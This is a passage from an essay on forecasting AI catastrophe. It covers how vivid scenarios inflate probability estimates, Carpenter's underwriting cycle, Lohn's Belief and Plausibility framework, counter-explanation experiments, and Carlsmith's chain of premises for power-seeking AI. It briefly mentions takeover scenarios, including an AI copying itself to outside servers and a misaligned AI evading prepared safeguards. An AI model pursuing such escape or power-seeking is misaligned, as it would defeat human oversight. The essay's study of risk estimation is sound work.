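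The algebra is correct, but it measures the error against the underwriters' estimate, and nobody knows whether that estimate is right. If the true rate were once in a thousand years, the expected loss would be $50 million. The underwriters' $500 million would be ten times too high, and the careless analyst's $100 million would be closer. Carpenter and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that an analyst who writes no scenarios can't have a better estimate of the imagined risk than one who does.

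They allow for mistakes in the estimated losses but assume they average out to zero, making the total less precise without pushing it up or down. The explanation effect would push most estimates the same way, so averaging repeated estimates would not remove it.

The argument is most convincing for insurers and regulators who work from records of past claims. Specialists in AI risk, by contrast, have already read many scenarios, so their π for the familiar ones is probably close to 1, and another story about the same danger would correct very little. An analyst can also allow for unknown harms without describing them, for example by adding a margin to the total. Writing scenarios is a better way to choose that margin only if the new scenarios reveal real harms that the analyst had missed.

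### Separating the writers from the estimators

Carpenter and colleagues propose a cycle with two groups:

1. An agency, which could be an insurer, a non-profit organisation or a government body, writes a detailed account of one catastrophe.
2. A separate community of underwriters, people who price risks for insurance, estimates its probability over a set period and the losses if it happened.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters watch for real events and update their estimates of those.
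4. The agency combines the estimates for observed and imagined events into a new total.
5. The agency publishes the narrative and the revised estimates.
6. The agency writes a new narrative, and the cycle repeats for as long as another round seems worth its cost.

They model this on an exercise in US terrorism insurance. Federal law requires insurers to work through hypothetical attacks, and the 2024 exercise described one in Atlanta with an exact time and place. Each insurer had to estimate its losses from property damage, interrupted business and workers' compensation claims. Although nothing like the attack had ever happened, insurers could do this by checking what they covered in the affected area.

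The part of the exercise that Carpenter and colleagues quote doesn't include estimating the probability of the attack. It is useful evidence that professionals can estimate the financial cost of an imaginary disaster, but not that they can judge how likely one is. The explanation effect would distort their judgment of likelihood.

There are good reasons for someone other than the writer to estimate a scenario's probability. A person who has spent weeks making a story convincing is badly placed to judge its odds, and may want others to take it seriously. Carpenter and colleagues argue that independent underwriters can approach a terrifying story sceptically and give it a very low frequency. But if the underwriters are as anxious as the writers, they add, the total estimated risk could cross a level at which a regulator would delay or ban a technology, even though the true risk was too small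 to justify doing so. In their model this is most likely in the early rounds, because each new estimate changes the average less as estimates accumulate.

All of this comes from a mathematical model, and the benefit of separation depends on the model's assumptions. Two of these are that the groups are independent and that the underwriters' errors about frequency shrink as the imagined calamity gets larger. Neither has much experimental support, and there is some reason to doubt the second. Szpunar and Schacter found that repetition made emotional events seem more plausible but not neutral ones, and the largest calamities are likely to be the most upsetting.

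Underwriters who are independent of the writers can still be influenced by the story, because they have to read it. In the soft-drink and word-association experiments, a scenario or answer supplied by someone else was enough to influence people's judgments. Publishing each narrative adds to this exposure, and by the twentieth round an experienced underwriter will have read twenty disaster scenarios and estimated their probabilities.

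The agency could measure this by giving some underwriters the full narrative and others a plain list of its facts, as in the experiment outlined earlier for AI experts. If those who read the narrative gave higher probabilities, separating writers from estimators would not have fully removed the effect.

In the model, more detailed stories make loss estimates more precise, which makes sense because an insurer can't calculate its losses without knowing where the disaster strikes. But the probability of an attack at one street corner at a particular hour is almost zero, and a government wants the probability of any attack of that general kind. The underwriters should therefore estimate losses from the detailed story and probability from a broader description. The agency also has to make sure that its categories don't overlap, or it will count the same risk twice when it adds them up.

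Carpenter and colleagues recognise that writers may favour dramatic events or ones that resemble familiar scenarios, and recommend varied teams and audits. They maintain that even biased scenario writing improves risk assessment as long as it produces new scenarios. This seems too generous, because a new scenario with a badly inflated probability can make the total risk estimate less accurate. Their suggestion that narratives include points where someone could intervene is more promising. Society could prepare those interventions, and underwriters would have a reason to consider how the disaster might not happen.

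Publishing the narratives has other risks. Attackers could learn from them, and a misaligned AI system might avoid the behaviour people had prepared for and choose something they had not imagined. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some scenarios private. But secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to check the estimates, and outside criticism is one of the few protections against a group persuading itself to accept a high estimate.

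### Belief and plausibility

Even a careful underwriter may not know what probability to give, because they may see almost no evidence that a catastrophe will happen and almost none that it won't. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, offers policymakers alternatives to a single probability.

Lohn explains Belief and Plausibility with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, and one has a star while the other two are blank. At least one side has a star, so your Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so its Plausibility is 4/6. If you guess from the sides you have seen, you might call the probability 1/3. Belief measures the evidence for an outcome, and Plausibility is one minus the evidence against it. The difference between them measures your ignorance, which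 here comes from the three sides you haven't seen.

An expert on AI risk can divide 100% between evidence for catastrophe, evidence against it and ignorance. Lohn calculates the probability of catastrophe by dividing the evidence for it by the total evidence for and against it. He uses the sceptics and the concerned group from the adversarial collaboration to show that people with very different probabilities could have the same Belief. The divisions below are his illustrations, since nobody asked the groups for theirs.

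| Group | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |

If the groups really thought this way, they would agree on how strong the case for catastrophe was and disagree about the case against it. A new catastrophe scenario would then do little to settle the dispute. It would help more if the sceptics explained why they are so confident that a catastrophe won't happen.

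The probabilities in the table depend heavily on how the calculation handles ignorance. Dividing by the known evidence amounts to assuming that the unknown part would split in the same proportions as the known part. If it split evenly instead, the sceptics' probability would be about 25% and the concerned group's about 50%. Neither rule is obviously right, which is a good reason to ask about ignorance directly. It also suggests that the answers may not convert back into one reliable number.

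Combining experts' estimates creates a similar problem. Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each estimate represents ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%, because both have evidence for catastrophe and neither has evidence against it. If the rest represents evidence against catastrophe, the combined figure is 3% or 4.2%, depending on the rule used to combine them. These calculations treat the experts as independent sources. Experts who have read the same scenarios are not independent, and Lohn recommends a method closer to averaging for people who are judging the same evidence.

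The method is mainly useful for studying scenarios because it separates showing that something could happen from showing that it will. Suppose a reader starts with 1% evidence for catastrophe, 59% against and 40% ignorance. A scenario then refutes one of the reader's reasons for thinking catastrophe impossible, which moves 20 points from "against" to "ignorance". Plausibility rises from 41% to 61%, but Belief stays at 1%. By Lohn's formula, the probability rises from 1.7% to 2.5%. If Belief had risen to 10%, it would be fair to ask what evidence in the scenario justified the increase.

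Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will occur and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The second question would at least make experts look for reasons the event won't occur. No one seems to have tested whether these questions reduce the effect of a vivid scenario, which could bias answers to the first question as much as it biases an ordinary probability estimate. Lohn accepts that experts have less practice with Belief and Plausibility, that different ways of combining answers can give strange results, and that nobody can check the answers against outcomes.

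People may also misread the numbers. Plausibility is near 100% for anything we know almost nothing about, including many disasters that won't happen. Lohn expects that such large figures may motivate stronger policies, but a minister who hears that extinction is "99.85% plausible" could easily take it for a forecast.

### What each use of a scenario requires

People ask scenarios to do several jobs, and the evidence that suffices for one can be inadequate for another.

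| Use | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Discovering a neglected harm | A workable route that readers had overlooked |
| Choosing a flexible plan | Several futures that differ in ways that matter to the plan |
| Estimating losses | Details of the place, the scale and the likely response |
| Ranking safeguards | Comparisons that hold up under different assumptions |
| Estimating the probability of catastrophe | A broad definition of the event, all the known routes to it, and evidence on both sides |
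| Deciding whether a risk exceeds a limit | A cautious upper estimate with an allowance for unknown routes |

The uses near the top of the table can help planners without anyone deciding how likely a scenario is. At the last of the transport workshops, for example, Phadnis and colleagues asked 27 experts how to fund 13 types of infrastructure. After the experts had worked through several scenarios, the share of answers that favoured committing money to specific projects fell from 65% to 50%, and more flexible options became more popular.

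Jackson and colleagues point out that two risk models can disagree widely about the expected damage and still agree on which safeguard would reduce it most. If reading a scenario inflated every estimate by the same proportion, the ranking of safeguards would stay the same. But if it inflated only the estimate for the danger it described, it would distort the ranking by making the safeguard against that danger look better than it should.

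Scenarios are hardest to use when judging whether a risk is within an acceptable limit, because missing routes to catastrophe can put a model's result below the limit and inflated estimates can put it above. An agency that uses a scenario for this purpose should ask its estimators for the probability of the broad event before and after they read the narrative, and have them name the fact that justified any change.

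## Explaining the opposite outcome as a corrective

The main remedy psychologists have tried for the explanation effect is counter-explanation, in which a person who has explained how one outcome could happen then explains how a different one could. A forecaster who has described how AI destroys humanity would then describe how humanity gets through the century safely, and only then give a probability. In several experiments, counter-explanation brought estimates back to the level of people who had explained nothing. It can fail when the alternative seems far-fetched, and few of the experiments checked whether the corrected estimates were accurate.

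### Reasons for being wrong

In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) tested a simple version of this corrective on people answering quiz questions. Each question, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome, had two possible answers. People chose one and gave the probability that they were right. For some questions, they first wrote down every reason they could find for and against each answer. In a second experiment, other people chose an answer and then wrote one or two reasons.

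The table shows how far average confidence exceeded the share of correct answers, in percentage points.

| What people wrote | Ordinary questions | Questions with written reasons |
|---|---|---|
| All reasons for and against both answers | 9.1 | 2.8 |
| One reason supporting their answer | 9.8 | 9.4 |
| One reason against their answer | 7.4 | 5.2 |
| One reason of each kind | 6.7 | 5.7 |

Listing every reason made people less confident and helped them get more answers right. Of the three shorter exercises, only writing a contrary reason by itself clearly improved calibration. That improvement shows only in a measure that compares confidence with accuracy at each level of confidence, and the fall in average overconfidence could be due to chance. Writing a supporting reason changed nothing, presumably because people think of those anyway.

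People found contrary reasons hard to produce. Koriat and colleagues dropped 11 of the 66 people in the group asked for contrary reasons because they had mostly written supporting ones. When people wrote one reason of each kind, the contrary reason often only qualified the supporting one. An AI expert asked for one reason to expect a catastrophe and one reason not to might similarly write that AI systems could seize control, and then that developers might notice in time, which only qualifies the same catastrophe scenario.

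Asking people to be fair doesn't seem to be enough. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) compared this approach with asking people to consider the opposite possibility, in experiments on how people judge new evidence about social issues and test their impressions of someone's personality. Considering the opposite made people less biased, but as Hirt and Markman report, warning them about bias and telling them to be unbiased did not help. One version of the exercise asks people who are judging a study whether they would think as highly of it if it had reached the opposite conclusion. This gives them a specific task, while an instruction to be unbiased is of little use to someone who already feels unbiased.

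Motivation may still matter. Hirt and Markman also describe a 1995 experiment in which Schuette and Fazio told people that they would have to justify their judgments to others and that their judgments would be compared with those of a panel of experts. These people showed no bias in judging the evidence, even without being told to consider the opposite.

### Why a second explanation works

A second explanation could change an estimate in at least three ways. People might average the two outcomes they had explained, become confused and choose the middle of the scale, or start thinking about the whole range of outcomes again. Hirt and Markman ran three studies to find out which happens.

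Study 1 used data from 307 students who read about two firefighters, one successful and one unsuccessful. They also saw each firefighter's answers to a test of preferences for risky or cautious actions. Half of each firefighter's answers were risky, so the evidence favoured no conclusion. Some students explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters, some why they might make worse ones, and some why risk-taking might make no difference. Others explained one of these possibilities and then another. All the students then rated the relationship between risk-taking and success as a firefighter from 1 (highly negative) to 13 (highly positive), with 7 meaning no relationship.

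Students who explained nothing gave an average rating of 8.2. Explaining why risk-takers do worse lowered the rating to 5.9, and explaining why they do better raised it to 10.1. Six groups gave two explanations, one group for each pair in each order, and their averages fell between 8.2 and 8.9. None of these six groups differed detectably from the group that explained nothing.

This rules out simple averaging, which would have given a much lower rating to "worse, then no difference" than to "better, then no difference". Confusion doesn't explain the ratings either, because they stayed clearly above 7 and the students were as confident as everyone else. When giving reasons for their ratings, students who had given two explanations mentioned 1.6 possible relationships on average, about the same as students who had explained nothing. Those who had given one explanation mentioned 1.3. A first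 explanation seems to stop people thinking about alternatives and a second seems to get them started again, as Koehler's account of the explanation effect would predict.

In Study 2, Hirt and Markman gave 548 students detailed statistics about two fictional high school football teams, Norwood and Medway, that were about to play each other. Students who explained a convincing win by one team became more likely to predict that it would win. Surprisingly, this bias disappeared if they also explained a narrow win by the same team, whichever win they explained first.

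Students who had explained two Medway wins still had one-sided memories. They said that 69% of the facts they recalled that favoured either team favoured Medway, compared with 62% among students who had explained nothing. But the two groups made about the same predictions, so a second explanation doesn't seem to work by making facts about the other side easier to remember.

This result is a weak basis for conclusions about AI. Fewer than 60 students explained each pair of wins by the same team, too few to show that the bias had gone completely. The result is also hard to reconcile with Tetlock's scenario exercises, and with the research on unpacking, because narrow and convincing wins are two parts of one event. There is no good reason to expect a second story about an AI catastrophe to cancel the effect of the first.

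### Plausible and implausible rivals

Study 3 is the closest of the three to real forecasting. Early in the 1993 baseball season, Hirt and Markman recruited 115 people who considered themselves knowledgeable about the sport. After reading about all seven teams in one division of the US major leagues, most participants explained how the Montreal Expos might finish first. Some then explained how another team might. Finally, everyone estimated the probability that the Expos would win the division.

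The last column divides each group's odds by those of the group that explained nothing.

| What the group explained | Judged chance of an Expos win | Odds compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.9% | 1.0 |
| Expos | 68.6% | 2.6 |
| Expos, then St. Louis Cardinals | 45.3% | 1.0 |
| Expos, then Chicago Cubs | 51.4% | 1.3 |
| Expos, then a rival of their choice | 45.1% | 1.0 |
| Expos, then Florida Marlins | 64.5% | 2.1 |

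Explaining an Expos win multiplied the odds participants gave it by about 2.6. If the same factor applied to rare events, a 1% estimate would rise to about 2.5% and a 5% estimate to about 12%. This is an extrapolation, since nobody in the study judged anything so unlikely, but an effect of ordinary size for a psychology experiment could more than double a small estimate.

The Cardinals and the Cubs were believable winners, and explaining a win by either removed most or all of the effect. The Marlins were in their first season, when new teams usually do badly, and explaining how they might win barely reduced it. People who explained a Marlins win were also about as confident in their Expos prediction as people who had explained only an Expos win. Among everyone who explained a rival's win, those who thought the rival was less likely to win gave the Expos higher estimates.

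Explaining a win by a plausible rival also apparently led people to notice the strongest competitor for themselves. The Philadelphia Phillies were leading the division at the time, but nobody had to explain a Phillies win. People who had explained a plausible rival ranked the Phillies about second on average, while those who had explained only the Expos, or the Expos and the Marlins, ranked them about third. The rival they had explained hardly moved in their rankings.

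Hirt, Kardes and Markman (2004), in *Activating a mental simulation mind-set through generation of alternatives*, repeated the comparison with basketball, using 228 students across eight conditions. Explaining a win by the Portland Trail Blazers raised estimates of their chances, and then explaining a win by the strong Los Angeles Lakers brought those estimates back down. But students who explained a Portland win and then a win by the Los Angeles Clippers, a consistently bad team, rated Portland's chances higher than students who explained only a Portland win. Explaining an implausible alternative can therefore leave estimates higher than explaining no alternative, perhaps because failing to make a case for it makes the original outcome look inevitable.

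### Knowing the subject

People who know more about a subject seem to be harder to sway. In Study 2, a single explanation had less influence on the predictions of students who did better on a short football quiz. Hirt and Markman note that a 1985 study by Hirt and Sherman found the same thing.

The baseball evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Among people who explained only an Expos win, those who scored higher on a baseball quiz gave the Expos a lower chance. But the higher scorers also knew that the Phillies were leading, which was a good reason to doubt the Expos whatever they had explained. The football result is more convincing because the teams were fictional, so nobody could have had outside information about them.

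It is unclear how much AI specialists' knowledge protects them. Football fans can learn which facts predict a win because they see hundreds of results, but AI specialists have never seen an AI catastrophe. Much of what they know about how one might unfold comes from the same scenarios that may be influencing their estimates. They do know a lot about how AI systems behave and how companies test them, which could help them reject a scenario that depends on an unrealistic step.

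### Asking for too many alternatives

*When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) found that listing ten alternatives worked less well than listing two against hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once you know it happened. Students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Most of them learned who had supposedly won, and some then listed two or ten ways the other side could have won. In the second experiment, 79 students gave the probability they would have assigned to the winner if they hadn't known the result.

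| What students knew and did | Probability given to the reported winner |
|---|---|
| Did not know the result | 48% |
| Knew the result, listed nothing | 58% |
| Knew the result, listed two alternatives | 54% |
| Knew the result, listed up to ten alternatives | 68% |

The students in the first row estimated how likely one of the two sides was to win. Those asked for ten alternatives listed nearly nine on average, but found it hard. Sanna and colleagues think the students took this difficulty as a sign that the war could hardly have gone differently. Listing two alternatives was easy, but the drop from 58% to 54% could be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that a short list works.

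Two later papers fit this explanation. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, people listed four or twelve ways that a football game or the 2000 US presidential election might have turned out differently. Listing twelve increased hindsight bias, except among people who blamed their difficulty in thinking of that many on their own lack of knowledge. *Belief Perseverance* describes experiments in which people continued to believe a reported outcome after learning that the report was unfounded. Listing many reasons for a different outcome strengthened this belief.

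But the underlying idea, that people treat difficulty in thinking of examples as evidence, has drawn heavy criticism. Research on it began with an experiment in which people rated themselves as less assertive after recalling twelve examples of their own assertive behaviour than after recalling six. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) reviewed this research. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) argues that journals' preference for positive results could fully explain the 200 significant findings in that review, and adds that the only preregistered replication does not support the effect. If so, the backfire may be much less reliable than the five experiments in these three papers suggest, and the role of ease in the availability account of the explanation effect would also be weaker.

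This dispute matters little in practice, because avoiding the danger takes almost no effort. Organisers of an expert panel can ask for one or two good alternatives and tell people to stop when they run out. The quiz participants who listed every reason they could think of were urged to give some for and some against each answer, which would have meant at least four per question. They averaged about three, and their calibration still improved.

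### Two accounts at once, and habits that carry over

In most of these experiments, people finished one explanation before they heard about another, which might give the first an advantage. Litchfield and Fan (2007), in *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation*, compared this with asking for two good explanations together. Students tried to explain suspected employee theft at a fast-food chain. Writing two explanations either way made them less willing to act before getting more information. Students who wrote both together were more confident in their second explanation than those who wrote them one after the other, and no less confident in their first.

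More confidence in the second explanation is useful if people would otherwise treat it as a formality. But in one of the two experiments, the students who wrote both explanations together also wanted to ask fewer further questions. The theft case had no correct solution, so the experiments can't show which method produced better judgments. In an earlier experiment by Anderson, which Hirt and Markman cite, people who explained both possible relationships before seeing any data were less biased afterwards. An AI panel could similarly ask its members to explain both outcomes before they read a scenario.

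The basketball study also tested whether practice on one question made people more open-minded about the next. After explaining a Portland win, some students named either two or eight other contenders for a football title or for an award for the best television comedy. When they returned to basketball, those who had named two contenders gave Portland a lower chance than those who had named eight, but only if they scored low on "need for structure", a preference for order and predictability.

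This is weak support for a general habit of considering alternatives. The comparison was between naming two contenders and naming eight, so we can't tell whether naming two reduced the bias or naming eight increased it. An AI panel would do better to repeat the exercise for each important question than to rely on a training session at the start.

### Trials with professionals

Nearly all of this evidence comes from students and sports fans, but some comes from people judging matters within their own profession. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer reported in 2000 that German car mechanics and dealers were less influenced by a suggested price for a used car after listing reasons why it might be wrong. However, that study tested a correction for anchoring, and dealers learn about used-car prices every week.

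Intelligence agencies use analysis of competing hypotheses, a method similar to counter-explanation but more elaborate, which Richards Heuer of the CIA developed. An analyst lists all reasonable hypotheses and the relevant evidence, then marks on a grid whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis. The analyst favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, not the one with the most evidence for it. This should stop a single vivid story from dominating the analyst's judgement.

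Trials of the method have been disappointing. Lehner and colleagues (2008) reported that it reduced bias towards an initial view only among participants with no professional experience of intelligence analysis. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) tested 50 working analysts, half of whom had recently trained in the method and used it, on a problem whose correct probabilities could be calculated. The trained analysts were better than the others at judging which information was useful, but their probability estimates were slightly less accurate. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) found that trained analysts did not follow all the steps, and that evidence that the method reduced bias was only mixed.

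These results don't refute counter-explanation, because marking a grid is a different task from working out how a rival outcome could happen. But Mandel and his co-authors applied a much tougher standard than Hirt and Markman. They asked whether estimates were right, while Hirt and Markman asked whether estimates returned to those of people who had explained nothing. Counter-explanation could meet Hirt and Markman's standard and still leave estimates wrong.

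### An instruction for AI forecasters

The obvious alternative to an AI catastrophe is that it doesn't happen, but "nothing happens" gives a forecaster no story to work through. The firefighter study suggests how to deal with this. Explaining why there was no relationship worked as well as explaining the opposite relationship, and the students who did so had to write down reasons. In the same way, experts should have to explain what prevents the catastrophe. A panel could use an instruction like this one:

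> Imagine that it is 2100 and AI has not caused a catastrophe as defined above. Describe one or two ways this could have come about. Say who did what, roughly when, and why it worked. Choose accounts you would defend to a colleague who disagrees, and stop if you run out. Then describe, at about the same length, the most plausible way AI could have caused a catastrophe by 2100. Finally, give your probability of a catastrophe by 2100, including routes you haven't described.

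One expert might write that an AI system copies itself to outside servers in the 2030s and does limited damage, after which governments require independent inspections before anyone trains a more powerful system. Another might write that progress slows for a decade because the next improvements need experiments that can't be rushed, and researchers use the time to develop reliable tests for deception. Both accounts are specific enough for a reader to examine, unlike a general statement such as "humanity rises to the challenge."

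The experts should choose these accounts themselves. In the baseball study, explaining a rival that participants chose themselves worked as well as explaining any that Hirt and Markman assigned. An organiser who supplies a standard account of success risks giving worried specialists one they find as implausible as a win by the Marlins or the Clippers. Someone who thinks international agreements on AI are hopeless may become more pessimistic after trying to explain how one succeeds.

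The instruction asks for both outcomes because experts differ in which one they have already thought through. A specialist who has spent years on catastrophe scenarios may rarely have worked through a detailed account of success, while a sceptic may rarely have worked through one of catastrophe. Giving a random half of the panel the two parts in reverse order would show whether order affects the answers. It did not in Hirt and Markman's experiments.

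Axt and To (2024), in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, mention a related exercise that needs no stories. People guessed quantities such as the weight of a grand piano, then guessed again as someone who disagreed with them would. The average of the two guesses was more accurate than when people made the second guess as someone who agreed with them. For AI catastrophe, the combined estimate would depend heavily on how the two guesses are averaged. An expert who says 10% and imagines a sceptic saying 0.1% gets about 5% from an ordinary average, but about 1% from the geometric mean of the odds.

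### Correction or an opposite bias

Explaining how a catastrophe is avoided could push an estimate too low, for the same reason that explaining a catastrophe can push it too high. Suppose an expert's estimate of 10% is already well founded. If explaining a safe outcome divided the odds by 2.6, the factor from the baseball study, the estimate would fall to about 4%. The expert would probably feel more balanced, even though the new estimate would be worse.

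The basketball study shows signs of overcorrection. Students low in need for structure responded so strongly to explaining a Lakers win that they gave Portland a lower chance than similar students who had explained nothing. The average for the whole group looked like a clean correction because students high in need for structure hardly responded. An expert panel could have the same problem, with its most open-minded members overcorrecting and the rest keeping their original estimates.

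Returning to the control group's average doesn't make an estimate accurate either. The evidence in the firefighter experiment contained no relationship, so a student going by it alone should have estimated a correlation of zero. Students who had explained nothing estimated 0.32, and those with two explanations estimated between 0.26 and 0.33. Students who had explained only why risk-takers do worse came closest to zero, at −0.17. These figures don't support Axt and To's description of the experiment as showing that a second explanation gave people a more accurate view of the evidence. Hirt and Markman had asked about the real relationship, so students could reasonably draw on what they already believed about firefighters. But the second explanation only returned their estimates to that belief, and no closer to the zero correlation in the data.

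The baseball control group's estimate may also have been wrong. The group gave the Expos a 46% chance while ranking the Phillies slightly higher. Giving the Phillies the same 46% would leave only 8% for the other five teams, four of which the group considered fairly plausible winners. Naming the Expos in the question may have inflated the estimate before anyone explained anything. The Phillies went on to win the division, although one result can't show that 46% was too high.

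The difficulty is greater with AI specialists because they have all read and discussed catastrophe scenarios. None of them resembles the control group, so there is no average estimate unaffected by such scenarios to return them to. It is also unknown how long a correction lasts, because people in the sports and firefighter experiments gave their estimates immediately after the exercise.

A trial could still answer part of the question by randomly assigning panel members to explain a catastrophe, a safe outcome, both or neither, then comparing their new estimates with ones they gave weeks earlier. If explaining a catastrophe raised estimates and explaining both left them unchanged, the two explanations would at least be cancelling out. To test whether the exercise improves accuracy, the same people would also need to do it for AI questions that resolve within a year, such as benchmark scores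 or company revenues. Experts in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress, so explaining why progress might be slow could easily make their forecasts on such questions worse.

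## Breaking a catastrophe estimate into steps and checking that the parts agree

Forecasters can use decomposition, which means breaking a scenario into steps, estimating the probability of each step and combining the estimates by the rules of probability. This makes people notice every step that has to happen, and it shows where two people with different totals disagree. But the estimates for the steps are judgments too, and the way a forecaster divides the event can raise or lower the total.

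### Chains and routes

A chain is a list of steps that must all happen, like the five-step takeover story described earlier. The forecaster multiplies their conditional probabilities.

A set of routes is a list of different ways to reach the same outcome. For two routes, the rule is:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Subtracting the probability that both routes occur prevents double counting. "A rogue AI causes a catastrophe" and "an engineered virus causes a catastrophe" overlap, because a rogue AI might engineer the virus. If each has a 5% chance and there is a 1% chance of both, the chance of at least one is 5% + 5% − 1% = 9%. If the routes can't occur together, the forecaster can add their probabilities.

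Engineers combine chains and routes in the same model. Jackson and colleagues trace the practice to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety, which broke a catastrophic failure into smaller events and gave each one a probability. They warn that the method suits reactors better than AI because engineers can list in advance most of the ways a reactor might fail.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written for the funder Open Philanthropy, contains the best-known chain of premises for AI catastrophe. The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or military strategy, and that can make plans and understand what power would let them do. The probability given for each premise is conditional on the earlier premises being true.

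| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Chance that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
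| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and said he would add perhaps one or two percentage points for catastrophes that don't fit every premise. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to above 10%. Even if the first two premises were certain, the original figures in the table for the other four would give only 9.9%. Expecting powerful AI sooner therefore isn't enough to explain the increase, unless he also became more worried about later steps or about catastrophes that don't fit the premises.

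Carlsmith warns that people may find it hard to imagine that all the earlier premises are true and to adjust their later answers accordingly. They may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to lower the result. He also notes that the product of the six probabilities is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, since a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives. But he points out that using very few premises can hide how many things have to happen.

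To check for these problems, Carlsmith also wrote a version with three premises, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%. Multiplied together, these again give about 5%. The agreement is only weak evidence that the number of premises doesn't matter, because he was trying to keep his answers consistent and says he had got used to thinking in terms of the original six. A better test would randomly assign experts to the short or the long version.

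His remarks about his own state of mind are relevant to whether his estimate was inflated. His central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations were salient at the time. He discussed the subject mostly with people who were already worried about it, and he expected this to distort his thinking in ways that were hard to correct. He also felt that the scenario was one very specific way the future could go, and that such visions usually turn out to be wrong. Multiplying six probabilities doesn't remove these influences, because each influence can affect all six.

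### The multiple stage fallacy

Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, argues that splitting almost any event into a long chain of steps reliably makes it look improbable. He calls this the multiple stage fallacy. His main example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 1.6%.

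Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes that people make with such chains:

- They don't update enough on the earlier steps. If Trump passes four stages, something about the forecaster's picture of the race was probably wrong, and the later stages should look easier.
- They leave out other routes, so that some listed steps aren't really necessary.
- They prefer probabilities near the middle of the scale, so a long enough list can make the product as small as the writer likes.

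By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets implied 74%. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the market prices also reflected months of new information. But it does show that forecasters can check a chain's conditional probabilities against events before the final outcome is known.

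Yudkowsky also criticised Kaufman's estimate of the probability that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps. For instance, his figure for the cryonics company going out of business assumed that society had not collapsed. He had looked for other ways cryonics could work and found none that added much. He had also wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance what probability would make him sign up.

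Kaufman agrees that the first mistake is a real danger, because nobody can fully imagine having already been surprised several times. He also admits that an early version of his model had so many categories for "other" problems that they added up to a 75% chance of failure. But he defends the method in general, because businesses routinely predict what share of visitors will become customers by estimating each step towards a purchase, and he says this works much better than guessing the final share.

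The dispute is partly about whether "fallacy" is the right name. The multiplication rule is correct, so a chain can go wrong only through its inputs or the routes it omits. Calling every long chain a fallacy lets a critic dismiss one without finding the bad input. Carlsmith adds that some events do require many things to happen, and that a bias in one method doesn't show that another method is better. Yudkowsky's two examples, one of them contested, are too few to establish how often chains mislead people.

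Eli Lifland raises a more specific objection in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He argues that Carlsmith's framing may lead readers to underestimate the risk because it focuses on how humanity might avoid a catastrophe, not on how it might reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely. If reaching safety takes many steps, any of them could fail, and the same reluctance to give extreme probabilities to the steps would make survival look too unlikely.

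In the dialogue *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a pessimistic character argues that if two dozen things change once AI becomes too powerful to correct, humans won't solve all the resulting problems on the first attempt. The other character asks whether this resembles the multiple stage fallacy. If people have a 90% chance of solving each of 24 problems, given that they solve the others, they have an 8% chance of solving them all. At 99% each, they have a 79% chance. A reader who can't judge which figure is closer to the truth therefore can't tell from this calculation whether disaster or survival is more likely.

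### How small errors add up

Conversely, *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that slightly overestimating the probability of each of many routes to an outcome can greatly inflate the total. It adds that people seldom calculate this total and more often call the case for the outcome "disjunctive", meaning that it could happen in many ways, so the overestimate stays hidden.

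The table assumes that each probability in a chain is conditional on the earlier steps and that the routes are independent. The total is therefore one minus the chance that none of the routes happens.

| Structure | Each part | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Six steps that must all happen | 95% | 74% |
| Six steps that must all happen | 80% | 26% |
| Six steps that must all happen | 70% | 12% |
| Eight separate routes | 0.1% | 0.8% |
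| Eight separate routes | 1% | 7.7% |
| Eight separate routes | 2% | 15% |

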